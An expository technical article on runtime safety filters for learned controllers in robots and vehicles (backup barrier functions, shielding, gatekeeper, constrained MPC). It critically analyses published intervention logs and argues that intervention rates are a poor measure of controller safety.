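For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and a backup that brakes at $a$, the margin is the distance left after stopping, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. The condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

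At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, with $a = 5$ m/s², the car could stop with a margin of 10 m. If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the limit on acceleration is zero, so the filter cancels any proposed acceleration. If $\gamma$ is 2 per second, the filter allows acceleration up to 5 m/s². When the margin is zero, the limit is $-a$, which is full braking.

The backup controller shapes this limit, but the machine normally does not carry out the backup manoeuvre. The backup also guarantees that a permitted action exists. If the machine follows the trajectory the filter has just simulated, the smallest margin on the rest of that trajectory cannot fall, so the backup's action meets the condition.

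The simulation of the backup has to be long enough for the backup to reach the base set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) demonstrates this on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend about 11 m into a slot one metre wide. Its backup controller climbs out and hovers above the slot. The standard filter stopped the quadrotor at a height of 8.64 m when it simulated the backup for five seconds, and at 5.04 m when it simulated 7.5 seconds. The quadrotor reached the goal only when the filter simulated ten seconds. It was in no danger at 8.64 m, but the backup could not have climbed back from any lower in five seconds.

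Uzun and Daş address this by storing regions from which the backup is already known to work. The filter places small balls of states along simulated backup trajectories. The backup controller carries every state in one ball into the next, and the last ball lies inside the base set or a ball stored earlier. They proved that a system starting in the union of these balls and the base set stays there under the backup controller, and that it reaches the base set from any ball in finite time. A five-second simulation can therefore end in a stored ball instead of the base set.

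Three additions during the flight lowered the height at which the quadrotor could safely come to rest from 8.64 m to 5.33, 2.36 and finally −0.49 m, just below the goal. By the end the filter held 6,229 balls, which added at most 0.5 ms to each step. Simulating for ten seconds instead of five would have added about 1.3 ms. From the fifteenth second on, the filter left every action unchanged, although the main controller stayed the same. With a filter of this kind, a falling intervention rate may mean only that the filter has stored more balls.

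In *FastBridge*, Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026) tested a backup control barrier function on a real 0.46 kg quadrotor. They represented the obstacles as 87,356 ellipsoids. They proved that the backup, which brakes to a hover, never issues commands that exceed the rotor limits. If the solver finds no permitted action, the filter applies the backup directly.

That happened once in 4,092 decisions over four flights. In 2.8% of the decisions, the state was outside the certified set, so the simulated backup trajectory had lost its guarantee. The quadrotor kept at least 0.167 m of clearance. Tscholl and colleagues attribute the single event and the states outside the set to differences between the model and the hardware, including a delay of about 80 ms between measuring the state and acting on it. Because the main controller was a conventional path tracker, they are evidence of errors in the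 filter's model and don't tell us anything about learned controllers.

### Switching when the backup would stop working

*Model predictive shielding* replaces an unsafe action with the backup's action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* traces the method to Bastani's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2021). The filter simulates the learned controller for one step and the backup after that. It sends the learned controller's action to the motors if this trajectory is safe and ends in the terminal set, and otherwise sends the backup's action. Since the filter accepts an action only if the backup works from the next state, the backup is always available when the filter rejects an action.

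When the network in the car example proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², this filter brakes at 5 m/s², whereas the predictive safety filter would coast. The test can also reject a safe controller. Suppose a car is driving in a clear lane, and its backup is to move to an empty lane two lanes over. If another car is in the middle lane, the backup would fail now but work a few seconds later. The filter tests the backup only from the next step, where it fails, so the filter overrides the driving controller and starts the lane change.

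*Gatekeeper*, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou published in 2023 and extended in 2024, tries many times for switching to the backup and keeps the longest stretch of the main controller's trajectory after which the backup still works. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* proves that shielding is the special case in which the filter tries only one switching time, so gatekeeper accepts every proposal that shielding accepts. If gatekeeper searches only a short way ahead or spaces the switching times widely, it loses most of its advantage and behaves almost like shielding.

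The review compared the designs in two simulations, with five randomised starts in each. In the first, a robot had to pass through a hallway with a faster obstacle that filled its width, and the robot's backup was to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drove on a five-lane highway, and its backup was to change lanes.

| Share of time steps in which the main controller's action was unchanged | Hallway | Highway |
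|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | 100% |

Only gatekeeper let the robot reach the end of the hallway. With the other two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. The intervention rate in the hallway ranged from 12.5 to 71.2% of time steps with the same main controller. On the highway, gatekeeper never intervened and the car drove safely, so the main controller needed no filter in those runs. Shielding still overrode the main controller in about a third of time steps. None of the main controllers was learned, but the comparison shows that the intervention rate depends on which filter is used.

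*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proves safety by an argument much like the one for stored plans. A candidate trajectory follows the main controller until a switching time, then follows the backup into a set that the backup controller never leaves. The filter checks only the finite part of the trajectory before it reaches that set. The machine commits to a candidate that passes, and if none passes, it continues along the last committed trajectory.

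They also bound the performance that this method gives up. A candidate incurs cost only after it switches away from the main controller's plan. The best possible safe trajectory has a cost of at least zero, so the candidate can be worse than the best by at most its own cost. If the cost counts the seconds spent off the plan, and the filter certifies six seconds of a ten-second plan, the loss is at most four seconds. An engineer who logs the certified time gets a graded warning before any switch. The certified time averaged 6 seconds in both of the review's simulations with gatekeeper, while shielding can never certify more than one update interval.

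Later work extends the check to several vehicles. In *R3R* (2025), each vehicle broadcasts its committed trajectory, and the others test their new candidates against it. A candidate can therefore fail because a neighbour replanned first. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) applies the method to formation flight in cities. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2026) builds a shielding-style check into a diffusion-based planner.

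### Switching when two controllers disagree

All of these filters simulate the future, but *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (Lu and Mo, 2022) gives a rule that needs no simulation. At every step, a learned controller proposes an action $u_1$ and a fallback controller, known to be stable, proposes $u_0$. If $\|u_1 - u_0\|$ reaches a threshold $M$, the machine uses the fallback for the next $t$ steps. Earlier rules of this type switched when the measured state became too large. Lu and Mo study machines whose sensors give only noisy, partial information about the state, and they use the gap between the two actions as a sign of instability.

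A system with one state variable shows why the rule works. Let $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$. The fallback $u_0 = -0.7x$ halves the state at each step, while a badly trained controller, $u_1 = 0.3x$, multiplies it by 1.5. The gap between the two actions is $|x|$, so with $M = 2$ the fallback takes over once the state reaches 2, and the state never exceeds 3 if it starts below 2. With any other learned controller, the applied action is still within 2 of the fallback's action, so the system behaves like the stable fallback system with a disturbance of at most 2. In the long run, the state stays within $2/(1 - 0.5) = 4$.

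Lu and Mo prove the general version for linear systems with random noise. Let $J$ be the long-run average of a quadratic cost on the state and the action. For any learned controller,

$$J \le c_1 M^2 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the system, the fallback and the noise. If the learned controller is itself stable, the threshold and the dwell time $t$ are large enough, and $c$ is a positive constant of the system, then switching adds a cost of order

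$$t^{1/4} e^{-cM^2}.$$

Doubling $M$ quadruples the first term of the worst-case bound, but it also quadruples the exponent that makes needless switching rare. Since the worst-case bound holds for every $M$ and $t$, engineers can tune both by trial and error without destabilising the system.

A bounded average cost is a much weaker guarantee than never hitting a wall. The noise is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so the state can exceed any limit at some point.

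The trigger responds to large states as well as to bad controllers. Suppose the learned controller is $u_1 = -x$, which is better than the fallback because it reduces the state to a fifth of its value at each step. The gap is now $0.3|x|$, so a gust that pushes the state past 6.7 still causes a switch to the worse controller.

The dwell time matters because rapid switching can destabilise a system even if it is stable under each controller. Take two modes with the matrices

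$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Either one alone eventually shrinks the state to zero, but alternating between them at every step multiplies the state by about 4.5 every two steps.

Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, study how long to stay in each mode when the dynamics are unknown. An outside agent prescribes the modes one at a time, as a doctor might prescribe a series of treatments, and the algorithm chooses when to switch and how to control the system meanwhile. It must keep the expected size of the state under control from one switch to the next. The *regret* is the extra cost compared with a benchmark that has the true dynamics from the start. Up to logarithmic factors, its expected value is of order

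$$|\mathcal{M}|^{1/4}\, n_s^{3/4} + n_m,$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of modes, $n_s$ is the number of switches, and $n_m$ counts "malignant" switches, which tend to make later switches more costly. The first term grows more slowly than the number of switches, so its share per switch halves when there are 16 times as many. The second term gives no such improvement if a fixed share of switches is malignant. The result helps with choosing dwell times, but it does not cover a filter that falls back because two controllers disagree.

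### Weakening the terminal requirement

The proof for stored plans needs a terminal set that the terminal controller never leaves. Engineers can rarely compute a large one for a robot arm. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to learn a safe set for an MPC controller. The network estimates how fast an arm can move in a given position and still be able to stop. The method reduces this estimate by a safety margin and treats every slower state as safe.

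*Receding-constraint MPC* requires each plan to be in the safe set at some step, but not necessarily the last. If a plan reaches the set after 20 steps, then one step later the rest of that plan reaches it in 19. The solver therefore requires the next plan to be in the set after 19 steps, the following plan after 18, and so on. It also penalizes any plan whose last state is outside the set. As soon as a plan ends in the set, the requirement moves back to the end of the horizon.

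This needs only *N-step control invariance*, a term from *Receding-Constraint and Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* by Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues. From any state in the safe set, the arm must be able to return to the set in exactly $N$ steps, though it may leave in between. *Parallel-constraint MPC* solves many versions of the problem at once, each requiring the arm to be in the safe set at a different step, and keeps the plan that is in the set at the latest step.

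The controller aborts the task if no new plan renews the requirement before it gets too close to the present. The arm then follows its last plan to the safe state while a second processor computes how to bring it to rest from there. The safety proof assumes that the arm can stop from every state in the learned set and that the second processor finishes in time.

These assumptions often failed in simulation. Fontanari and colleagues ran the parallel version 500 times on a three-joint arm whose target was close to a joint limit. With a safety margin of 2%, 91% of its aborts failed. With a margin of 15%, 37% failed, and the share of all runs that ended in failure dropped from 13.4% to 1.8%. An abort failed either because the learned set contained a state from which the arm could not stop or because the solver missed a way to stop. The simulations also assumed that the second processor would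 finish within 5 ms, which it could not yet do.

At the 2% margin, 65% of aborts failed under receding-constraint MPC, a lower share than under the parallel version. The parallel version tended to start its aborts with the first joint closer to its limit, which may explain the difference. In a separate comparison on a four-joint arm, a controller that required every plan to end at a standstill never failed. Its terminal set is small but known exactly. That controller also had the highest average cost of the six that Fontanari and colleagues compared.

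The table lists what a log entry from each design would mean.

| Design | What makes it act | What a log entry means |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | No admissible plan starts with the proposed action | The distance to the nearest action that does start one. The cause may be danger, a short horizon or an uncertain model. |
| Backup control barrier function | The action would shrink the backup's safety margin too fast | The action exceeded a limit set by the backup, the simulation time and $\gamma$, possibly far from any danger. |
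| Model predictive shielding | The backup would fail after one more step | The backup does not work from the next state. The learned controller might have stayed safe. |
| Gatekeeper | The backup fails at every switching time tried | The search found no safe time to hand over to the backup. |
| Action-gap switching | The two controllers' actions differ by at least $M$ | The controllers disagree, perhaps only because the state is large. Either may be the better one. |
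| Receding- or parallel-constraint MPC | No new plan renews the safe-set requirement in time | The controller gave up the task, so there is at most one entry per run. |

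## Simulations that record why each proposal was rejected

A filter with a stored backup plan applies three tests to each proposal, so a simulation can log which tests each proposal failed. Hose and colleagues published such a log for three simulated systems. Clement and colleagues published one for two kinds of network in the first version of their paper, in March 2026, before they changed the acceptance test in November. Only one network in these logs, a feedforward network flying a quadcopter, had state-constraint violations in most of its rejections. For the others, nearly all rejected proposals missed the terminal set, failed the cost test or both.

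### The systems and the figures

Hose and colleagues' smallest system is a stirred-tank chemical reactor with two state variables. The network adjusts the cooling to hold the reactor at an unstable operating point. Their quadcopter must reach a point 14.5 cm from a wall without tilting more than 20 degrees. The third system is a chain of three masses joined by springs, fixed at one end and moved by the network at the other. No mass may cross a wall. All three networks learned by imitating plans from a robust MPC solver, and the closed-loop tests used 100,000 starting states.

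Clement and colleagues compared a feedforward network, which has a million parameters and outputs the whole plan at once, with a recurrent network, which has half as many and generates the plan one action at a time. They tested both on the same quadcopter and on two models of a car that must steer around circular obstacles and stop at a target. The *kinematic* model has four state variables and assumes the car always moves in the direction it points. The *dynamic* model has eight and includes sideways tyre forces and a steering delay. Each test used 1,000 starting states.

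The first three rows of the table are Hose and colleagues' results, and the other six are Clement and colleagues'.

| System and network | Horizon | Training data | Backup applied (%) | Reasons (% of rejections) | Unfiltered policy safe (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred tank, feedforward | 10 steps, 20 time units | solver plans | 48.8 | cost 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Quadcopter, feedforward | 10 steps, 1 s | 9.6 million solver plans | 8.16 | state 72.5, terminal 2.6, cost 40.6 | 84.8 |
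| Chain of masses, feedforward | 15 steps, 2 s | solver plans | 98.9 | state 0.1, terminal 99.8, cost 41.6 | 98.9 |
| Quadcopter, feedforward | 10 steps, 1 s | 9.6 million solver plans | 8.2 | state 72.5, terminal 2.6, cost 40–45 | 84.8 |
| Quadcopter, recurrent | 10 steps, 1 s | 9.6 million solver plans | 78.8 | state 9.2, terminal 98.5, cost 40–45 | 89.1 |
| Kinematic vehicle, feedforward | 40 steps, 0.4 s | 55,000 solver plans | 90.6 | state 0.0, otherwise terminal or cost | 92.2 |
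| Kinematic vehicle, recurrent | 40 steps, 0.4 s | 55,000 solver plans | 90.0 | state 0.0, otherwise terminal or cost | 92.9 |
| Dynamic vehicle, feedforward | 40 steps, 0.4 s | 116,000 solver plans | 94.4 | state 0.0, terminal 90.0, cost 79.6 | 54.1 |
| Dynamic vehicle, recurrent | 40 steps, 0.4 s | 116,000 solver plans | 95.6 | state 0.0, terminal 90.0, cost 71.6 | 58.7 |

The column for applied backups mixes units. Hose and colleagues count time steps, while Clement and colleagues say they count runs. However, the 8.2% in the fourth row cannot be a percentage of runs, as shown below.

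### How many rejections concerned safety

A plan can fail several tests at once, so the percentages in a row can add up to more than 100%. We can still estimate how many rejections had nothing to do with safety, because every rejected plan must have failed at least one test.

In Hose and colleagues' quadcopter simulation, between 72.5% and 75.1% of the rejected plans failed a safety test. The lower figure is the share that failed the state test, and the upper figure adds the share that failed the terminal test, assuming no plan failed both. The other 24.9 to 27.5% failed only on cost, so about a quarter of the rejections prevented no violation. The filter rejected a plan on safety grounds in about 6% of all time steps and on cost alone in about 2%.

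Cost was a reason for 40.6% of rejections, but at most 27.5% can have been for cost alone, so at least 13.1% of the rejected plans failed both the cost test and a safety test. The published algorithm compares costs only after a plan has passed both safety tests, so the logging code must also have computed the cost of plans that failed a safety test. Anyone reproducing the figures would need to do the same, because a program that stopped at the first failed test would log fewer cost rejections for the same flights.

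High cost was the only reason for at most 0.2% of rejections for the chain of masses, and at most 1.5% for the recurrent network on the quadcopter. On the dynamic vehicle, no plan failed the state test, so we can calculate the exact split. With the feedforward network, 20.4% of rejected plans only missed the terminal set, 10% only had too high a cost, and 69.6% did both. With the recurrent network, the shares were 28.4%, 10% and 61.6%.

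### The least safe network had the fewest interventions

Among Hose and colleagues' three systems, the quadcopter had the least safe network, with constraint violations in 15.2% of unfiltered runs, but also by far the lowest intervention rate, at 8.16% of time steps. The stirred tank's network violated a constraint in only 0.1% of unfiltered runs, yet the filter overrode it in almost half of all time steps. Judging the networks by their intervention rates would therefore wrongly rank the quadcopter's as the safest.

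The strict cost test explains the tank's high rate. Near the operating point, it compares two plans whose costs are both near zero. If the network's remaining errors were random, we would expect the backup to win roughly half of these comparisons. The observed 48.8% fits that guess, but confirming it would require the sizes of the cost differences, which the log doesn't include.

On the chain of masses, the filter applied the backup in 98.9% of time steps. (By coincidence, the unfiltered policy was also safe in 98.9% of runs.) Almost all the rejected two-second plans ended outside the terminal set, the small region where the terminal controller has a guarantee, but almost none crossed the wall. In 58.4% of rejections, the plan passed the cost test, so the network was evidently moving the chain reasonably well. The log doesn't show how far outside the terminal set the plans ended, because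 the filter records a miss by a millimetre and a miss by half a metre in the same way.

On the chain, the filter accepted only about one in ninety of the network's plans, and fifteen rejections in a row are enough to hand control to the terminal controller, which is a simple linear controller. That controller was probably moving the chain much of the time, so a safe record in the filtered runs is weak evidence about the network.

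The quadcopter's rejections are better evidence of network errors, because its one-second plans are usually long enough for it to stop. A tilt of 20 degrees gives a horizontal acceleration of about 3.6 m/s², so a quadcopter approaching the wall at 3 m/s, the highest starting speed along each horizontal axis, needs about 0.84 seconds to stop once it has tilted. This may be why so few of the feedforward network's plans missed the terminal set.

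The quadcopter's state constraints include both the wall and the tilt limit, and the log combines violations of the two. A plan that tilts slightly past the limit, to 20.1 degrees, would not harm a real quadcopter, but it counts the same as one that flies through the wall. Plans that brake hard tilt close to the limit, so a small imitation error can push them over it. The 15.2% of unfiltered runs with a violation may also include some of these harmless cases. An engineer would have to log the two constraints separately to know how often the network would have crashed the quadcopter.

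### Steps, runs and the meaning of "safe"

Clement and colleagues report that, on the quadcopter, the filter applied the backup in 8.2% of runs with the feedforward network and 78.8% with the recurrent one. Judged by these rates alone, the recurrent network needed the backup almost ten times as often, although it was safer than the feedforward network when neither had a filter.

The 8.2% cannot be a share of runs. If the filter never intervenes during a run, that run is identical to the unfiltered run from the same starting state. The theorem guarantees that the filtered run is safe, so the unfiltered one must be safe too. The filter must therefore intervene at least once in every run where the unfiltered policy would break a constraint. The unfiltered policy broke a constraint in 15.2% of runs, so the filter must have intervened in at least that share.

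The figure probably comes from Hose and colleagues, who measured 8.16% of time steps. The rest of the row also matches their results: 72% of plans admissible at the test states, 84.8% of unfiltered runs safe, and the same shares for the state and terminal tests. A fresh sample of 1,000 runs would be unlikely to reproduce these numbers. At a rate near 85%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so even the same network would give exactly 84.8% only about one time in thirty. Reusing a published baseline is normal practice, but here it seems to have put time steps and runs in the same column.

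Indirect evidence also suggests that the 78.8% is a share of runs. When Clement and colleagues tested the recurrent network's plans at 1,000 separate states, 83.6% passed both safety tests, so at most 16.4% missed the terminal set. If 78.8% were a share of time steps, about 78% of all plans would have missed the terminal set during the runs. States visited during a run differ from test states, but a gap that large would be surprising. A share of runs is easier to explain, because if each plan independently had a 16.4% chance of failing, 80% of runs would contain a failure within nine steps.

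Counting rejections per step for one network and per run for the other can account for the whole difference. If a filter rejects 8.2% of plans, independently at each step, about 79% of 18-step runs contain at least one rejection. Real rejections come in clusters, so runs would have to be longer to reach the same percentage, but the two networks could still have had similar intervention rates per step.

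The unit used for the reasons is also unclear. According to the caption, Clement and colleagues calculated them over the runs in which the filter applied the backup, but according to the text, they calculated them over the time steps. Time steps are the more natural unit because a plan fails a test at a particular step. A count by runs would need a further rule, such as counting a reason if it occurred at least once in a run. The overlap calculations above hold either way, but if the caption is right, those for Clement and colleagues' networks describe runs and not individual plans.

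The "safe" percentages are also labelled inconsistently, as results for the network without a filter in the caption but as safety under the filter in the text. The caption is more plausible, because the 84.8% for the feedforward quadcopter is Hose and colleagues' figure for the unfiltered policy, and the filtered figure should be 100% in a simulation with an exact model and an admissible first plan. If the text were right, the filter would have failed in over 40% of runs on the dynamic vehicle, and at least one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be false there.

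### Did the recurrent network make fewer dangerous plans?

With the recurrent network, state-constraint violations on the quadcopter fell from 72.5% to 9.2% of rejections, and terminal-set misses rose from 2.6% to 98.5%. Clement and colleagues conclude that the recurrent network largely removes feasibility violations.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because these are shares of all rejections, and that total changed. Suppose both intervention rates were shares of time steps. The feedforward network would then have proposed a state-constraint violation in $0.082 \times 0.725$, or 5.9%, of all steps, and the recurrent network in $0.788 \times 0.092$, or 7.2%. Violations would have become more common, and their share of rejections would have fallen only because terminal-set misses had increased so much. If the units differ, as they probably do, we can't compare the two numbers.

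Other results in the paper provide better evidence for the recurrent network. At the test states, 83.6% of its plans passed both safety tests, compared with 72% for the feedforward network. Without a filter, 89.1% of its runs were safe, compared with 84.8% for the feedforward network, a larger difference than we would expect from sampling 1,000 runs. It also needed 2,750 passes through the training data, while the feedforward network needed 100,000.

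It is less clear why nearly all of the recurrent network's remaining failures were terminal-set misses. The network builds its plan action by action, so errors may accumulate towards the end. An error in the last few actions has little time to push the quadcopter through a wall, but it can easily leave it outside the terminal set. The filter may instead be the cause. If the feedforward figures came from Hose and colleagues' program and the recurrent figures from a new one, a slightly smaller terminal set in the new program would produce more misses for any network.

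Running both networks through the same filter from the same starting states would settle this. That should be fairly easy, because Hose and colleagues' code repository links to the datasets and trained networks from the paper.

Clement and colleagues also retrained the recurrent network with less data, which gives a fairer comparison because the network design and presumably the filter stayed the same.

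| Training data | Plans that passed both safety tests (%) | Unfiltered runs safe (%) | Backup applied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.6 | 89.1 | 78.8 |
| One quarter | 83.5 | 87.5 | 78.4 |
| One tenth | 79.9 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

With a tenth of the data, the share of unsafe runs rose from 10.9% to 17.2%, while the intervention rate fell slightly. An engineer who monitored only the intervention rate would have missed that the network had become over 50% more likely to break a constraint. If the rate counts runs with at least one intervention, this is not surprising, because a run that already contains one terminal-set miss counts only once, however many worse plans the network adds to it.

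### Why the dynamic vehicle never failed the state test

On the dynamic vehicle, the unfiltered policy was safe in 54.1% of runs with the feedforward network and 58.7% with the recurrent one. Yet the filter logged no state-constraint violations for either network, and those violations include hitting an obstacle. It seems odd that networks that were unsafe in over 40% of runs never proposed a plan that would hit an obstacle.

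The short horizon offers one explanation, though this is an inference from the set-up and Clement and colleagues do not test it. A plan covers 0.4 seconds. Braking at the limit of 6 m/s² for that long removes 2.4 m/s. A car at speed $v$ that keeps its speed covers $0.4v$ metres within the horizon, but needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop. The two distances are equal at

$$v = 0.4 \times 12 = 4.8 \text{ m/s}.$$

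Above this speed, about 17 km/h, a plan to drive straight on can pass the state test when the car is already too close to an obstacle to stop. At 10 m/s, for example, the plan covers 4 metres and the stopping distance is 8.3 metres. If an obstacle is 6 metres ahead, the plan ends 2 metres short of it and passes. The car can't stop in time, though it might still steer around the obstacle. Of the two safety tests, only the terminal test can reject such a plan, so the danger would appear in the log as a terminal-set miss.

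The horizon can't be the whole explanation, because the kinematic vehicle has the same horizon and braking limit, yet over 92% of its unfiltered runs were safe. Something else makes the dynamic vehicle harder to drive, probably the tyre forces and the steering delay. The horizon would only explain why this difficulty doesn't show up in the log.

The two figures may instead describe different trajectories. The filter logs its reasons while it is in control, and on the dynamic vehicle it applied the backup in about 95% of runs. The backup may have kept the car away from places where the network would have driven into an obstacle. If the model was exact and any unfiltered run ended in a collision, the log cannot have come from the unfiltered runs. In the step before a collision, the network's action takes the car into the obstacle, so the first predicted state of its plan violates the constraint,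 and the state test would have to fail by that step.

Clement and colleagues show one example of such a collision. The unfiltered car drives well at first and then hits an obstacle, while the filtered car goes around it and stops at the target. They do not specify which vehicle model they used in this example.

Some of the unsafe runs may not have involved a collision. Clement and colleagues count a run as safe if it meets the state and input constraints throughout "and, where applicable, the terminal constraint". If the terminal constraint applied to the vehicles, a car that avoided every obstacle but did not finish in the terminal set would count as unsafe, and the dynamic vehicle's low score would partly reflect such runs.

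The terminal set may be causing the problem. For both networks, exactly 90.0% of the rejections included a terminal-set miss, although the networks differ in design and in how often they failed on cost. The rates may match because a miss depends mostly on where the car is. If the terminal set is a small region around the target parking position, no 0.4-second plan can reach it from several seconds away, whatever the network proposes. The filter would then log a miss at every step until the car was nearly there.

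But in that case the stored backup plan would miss the terminal set too, and the safety proof holds only if the backup is admissible from the start. Either the terminal set is large enough to include cars that are still moving, or many of these runs began without the safety guarantee. Clement and colleagues started each run with the remainder of a solver's plan, which suggests they intended the backup to be admissible. Whether it was depends on the size of the terminal set and the starting speeds, and they give only a symbol for the top speed, not a value.

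A simple experiment would separate most of these explanations. The engineer would let the network drive without a filter while all three tests ran in the background. For each violation, the engineer would record how far in advance each test first failed. If the state test failed only in the last 0.4 seconds and the terminal test had failed long before, the horizon would be the main reason for the zero. If the terminal test failed equally often in runs that ended well, it would carry little information about danger. The engineer could also use the log to count how many unsafe runs ended in a collision.

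### Most interventions on the kinematic vehicle were unnecessary

The kinematic vehicle gives the clearest evidence that a rejection does not mean the policy would have failed. With the feedforward network, the filter applied the backup in 90.6% of runs, but 92.2% of runs were safe without any filter. If both figures count runs from the same starting states, the filter must have intervened in all of the 7.8% of runs where the unfiltered policy failed. That leaves 82.8% of runs in which the filter intervened but the network would have broken no constraint without it.

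| Network | Runs in which the filter intervened (%) | Intervened, and unfiltered run unsafe (%) | Intervened, but unfiltered run safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic vehicle, feedforward | 90.6 | 7.8 | 82.8 |
| Kinematic vehicle, recurrent | 90.0 | 7.1 | 82.9 |
| Dynamic vehicle, feedforward | 94.4 | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| Dynamic vehicle, recurrent | 95.6 | 41.3 | 54.3 |
| Quadcopter, recurrent | 78.8 | 10.9 | 67.9 |

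On the kinematic vehicle, about eleven out of twelve runs with an intervention would therefore have been safe without the filter, compared with just over half on the dynamic vehicle. The two vehicles had almost the same intervention rate, although the dynamic vehicle's network was about six times as likely to fail without a filter.

On the kinematic vehicle, the two networks differ by only 0.7 percentage points in safe runs and 0.6 points in interventions, which chance alone could easily produce with 1,000 runs each. On the dynamic vehicle, the recurrent network's lead of 4.6 points in safe runs is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real, but the filter intervened slightly more often with that network than with the other.

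## Experiments that change the acceptance test or the training

When a filter rejects a proposal on cost, the log entry is the same whether the network planned badly or the stored backup was only slightly better. Logging the cost difference helps, but an engineer still has to decide how large a difference matters. The engineer can also look for the cause by changing either the test or the network. If relaxing the test makes the same network's rejections disappear, the test was the cause. The first network was the cause if the rejections disappear when a differently trained network faces the original test.

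Clement and colleagues ran several such experiments for the November 2026 revision of their paper. They simulated a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle that avoids obstacles and a robot arm. They trained three networks for each system and tested each network in 3,000 runs. With their relaxed cost test, the filter applied 97.2% to 99.1% of the proposals, depending on the system. In the runs that both controllers completed, the mean cost was within 0.3% of MPC's.

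### Relaxing the cost test

In a smaller comparison of 300 runs, Clement and colleagues switched between the strict cost test and the test with a shrinking tolerance.

| System | Proposals applied, strict test (%) | Proposals applied, test with tolerance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 35.7 | 98.3 |
| Robot arm | 4.4 | 97.1 |

The two safety tests stayed the same. With the tolerance, only 2.9% of the arm's proposals failed any test, so nearly all of the 95.6% that failed under the strict test must have failed on cost alone. This estimate is inexact because the arm follows different plans with and without the tolerance and visits somewhat different states, but that can hardly explain a gap of 93 percentage points. An engineer with only the strict log would have thought the arm's network almost useless.

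Clement and colleagues attribute the rejections to tiny cost differences near the target. Suppose the backup has a predicted cost of 0.0100 and the proposal 0.0101. The strict test rejects the proposal, even though nobody could see the difference in the arm's motion. If the last step had a cost of 0.002, the tolerance is 0.0018, well above the 0.0001 difference, so the proposal passes.

The quality of the backup probably contributes too. The runs in the main tests began with a plan from a solver, and the rest of a nearly optimal plan is nearly optimal from the next state. Any error in the network's plan then makes it slightly worse than the backup, wherever the arm is. Each rejection also keeps the solver's plan as the backup, so the next proposal is compared with it again. Once the filter accepts a proposal, the backup becomes the rest of the network's own plan, which is easier to match.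 The tolerance therefore affects which backup later proposals are compared with, as well as the margin, so the 97.1% figure does not mean that 97.1% of the plans came close to the solver's.

Unlike relaxing the cost test, relaxing a safety test can affect safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) tested filters for a battery-handling robot, where the hazard depends on how close the payload comes to the terminals. When one filter let the robot approach the danger zone faster, the hazard rate rose from 0.109 to 0.177.

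The same experiments also changed the backup while keeping each test fixed. Retreating from the danger reduced the hazard rate by about 0.20 from its unfiltered level of 0.269. Holding still was no safer than retreating, within measurement error, and lowered the task success rate by a further 0.28 to 0.30. Making the smallest possible correction was the least safe option, because it tended to leave the payload hovering at the edge of the danger zone. Designing a filter to intervene rarely and slightly can therefore make it less protective.

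### Following the backup without the network

When a filter rejects most of the network's proposals, the backup controls the machine most of the time, so it helps to know how well the backup performs alone. Clement and colleagues removed the network and had the machine follow its first plan to the end, then switch to the terminal controller. When the first plan was good, the total cost was 0 to 1.59% higher than with MPC.

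The small gap makes sense in a simulation with an exact model. The first plan predicts everything that happens, so replanning at each step helps little beyond adding steps at the end of the horizon. On a real machine, gusts and model errors would make replanning more valuable. The stored plans contain a feedback term that corrects small deviations, but they cannot respond to an obstacle that appears partway through.

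A filtered controller can therefore perform very well despite a high intervention rate. In these simulations, the filter could reject every proposal and still control the machine almost as well as MPC. Good performance also doesn't show that the network contributed much. When a filtered controller starts from a solver's plan and comes within 0.3% of MPC, little of that performance is due to the network, which could have improved the result by at most 1.59%.

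Runs that start from a poor first plan test the network better. In those runs, the backup's excess cost was as high as 71%, and the network's proposals removed most of it. Each needless rejection in such a run does considerable harm because it keeps the machine on a bad plan. The harm from an intervention therefore depends on the stored plan, which an intervention rate doesn't measure.

### Running the network without the filter

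Without the filter, the networks broke a constraint in 0.6 to 7.0% of runs, depending on the system. The filter was therefore still needed after the relaxed cost test had reduced rejections to between 0.9 and 2.8% of proposals.

It is harder to tell how many of the remaining rejections were necessary. Those rates average one to three rejections per run of 100 decisions, yet at most seven runs in a hundred needed the filter to prevent a violation. If the rejections were spread evenly across runs, most of them prevented no violation. They may instead have clustered in the few dangerous runs, but at the highest rates each of those runs would then have contained about forty rejections.

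A breakdown by reason would help, as it did for the March version of the paper, but the revision does not include one. The revision also cannot explain why the networks for the earlier dynamic vehicle were often unsafe without any recorded state-constraint violations. The revised vehicle has a linear model, while both earlier vehicles had nonlinear ones, so the new violation rates do not show that the networks improved on the old vehicle tasks.

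### What the statistical bound certifies

Clement and colleagues back their acceptance rates with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which bounds how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. It requires only that the observations are independent and lie in a known range. Here each observation is the fraction of proposals that the filter applied in one run, which always lies between 0 and 1. If $\bar A$ is the average over $n$ runs and $\mu$ is the expected value for a new run, then

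$$P\big(|\bar A - \mu| \ge r\big) \le 2e^{-2nr^2}.$$

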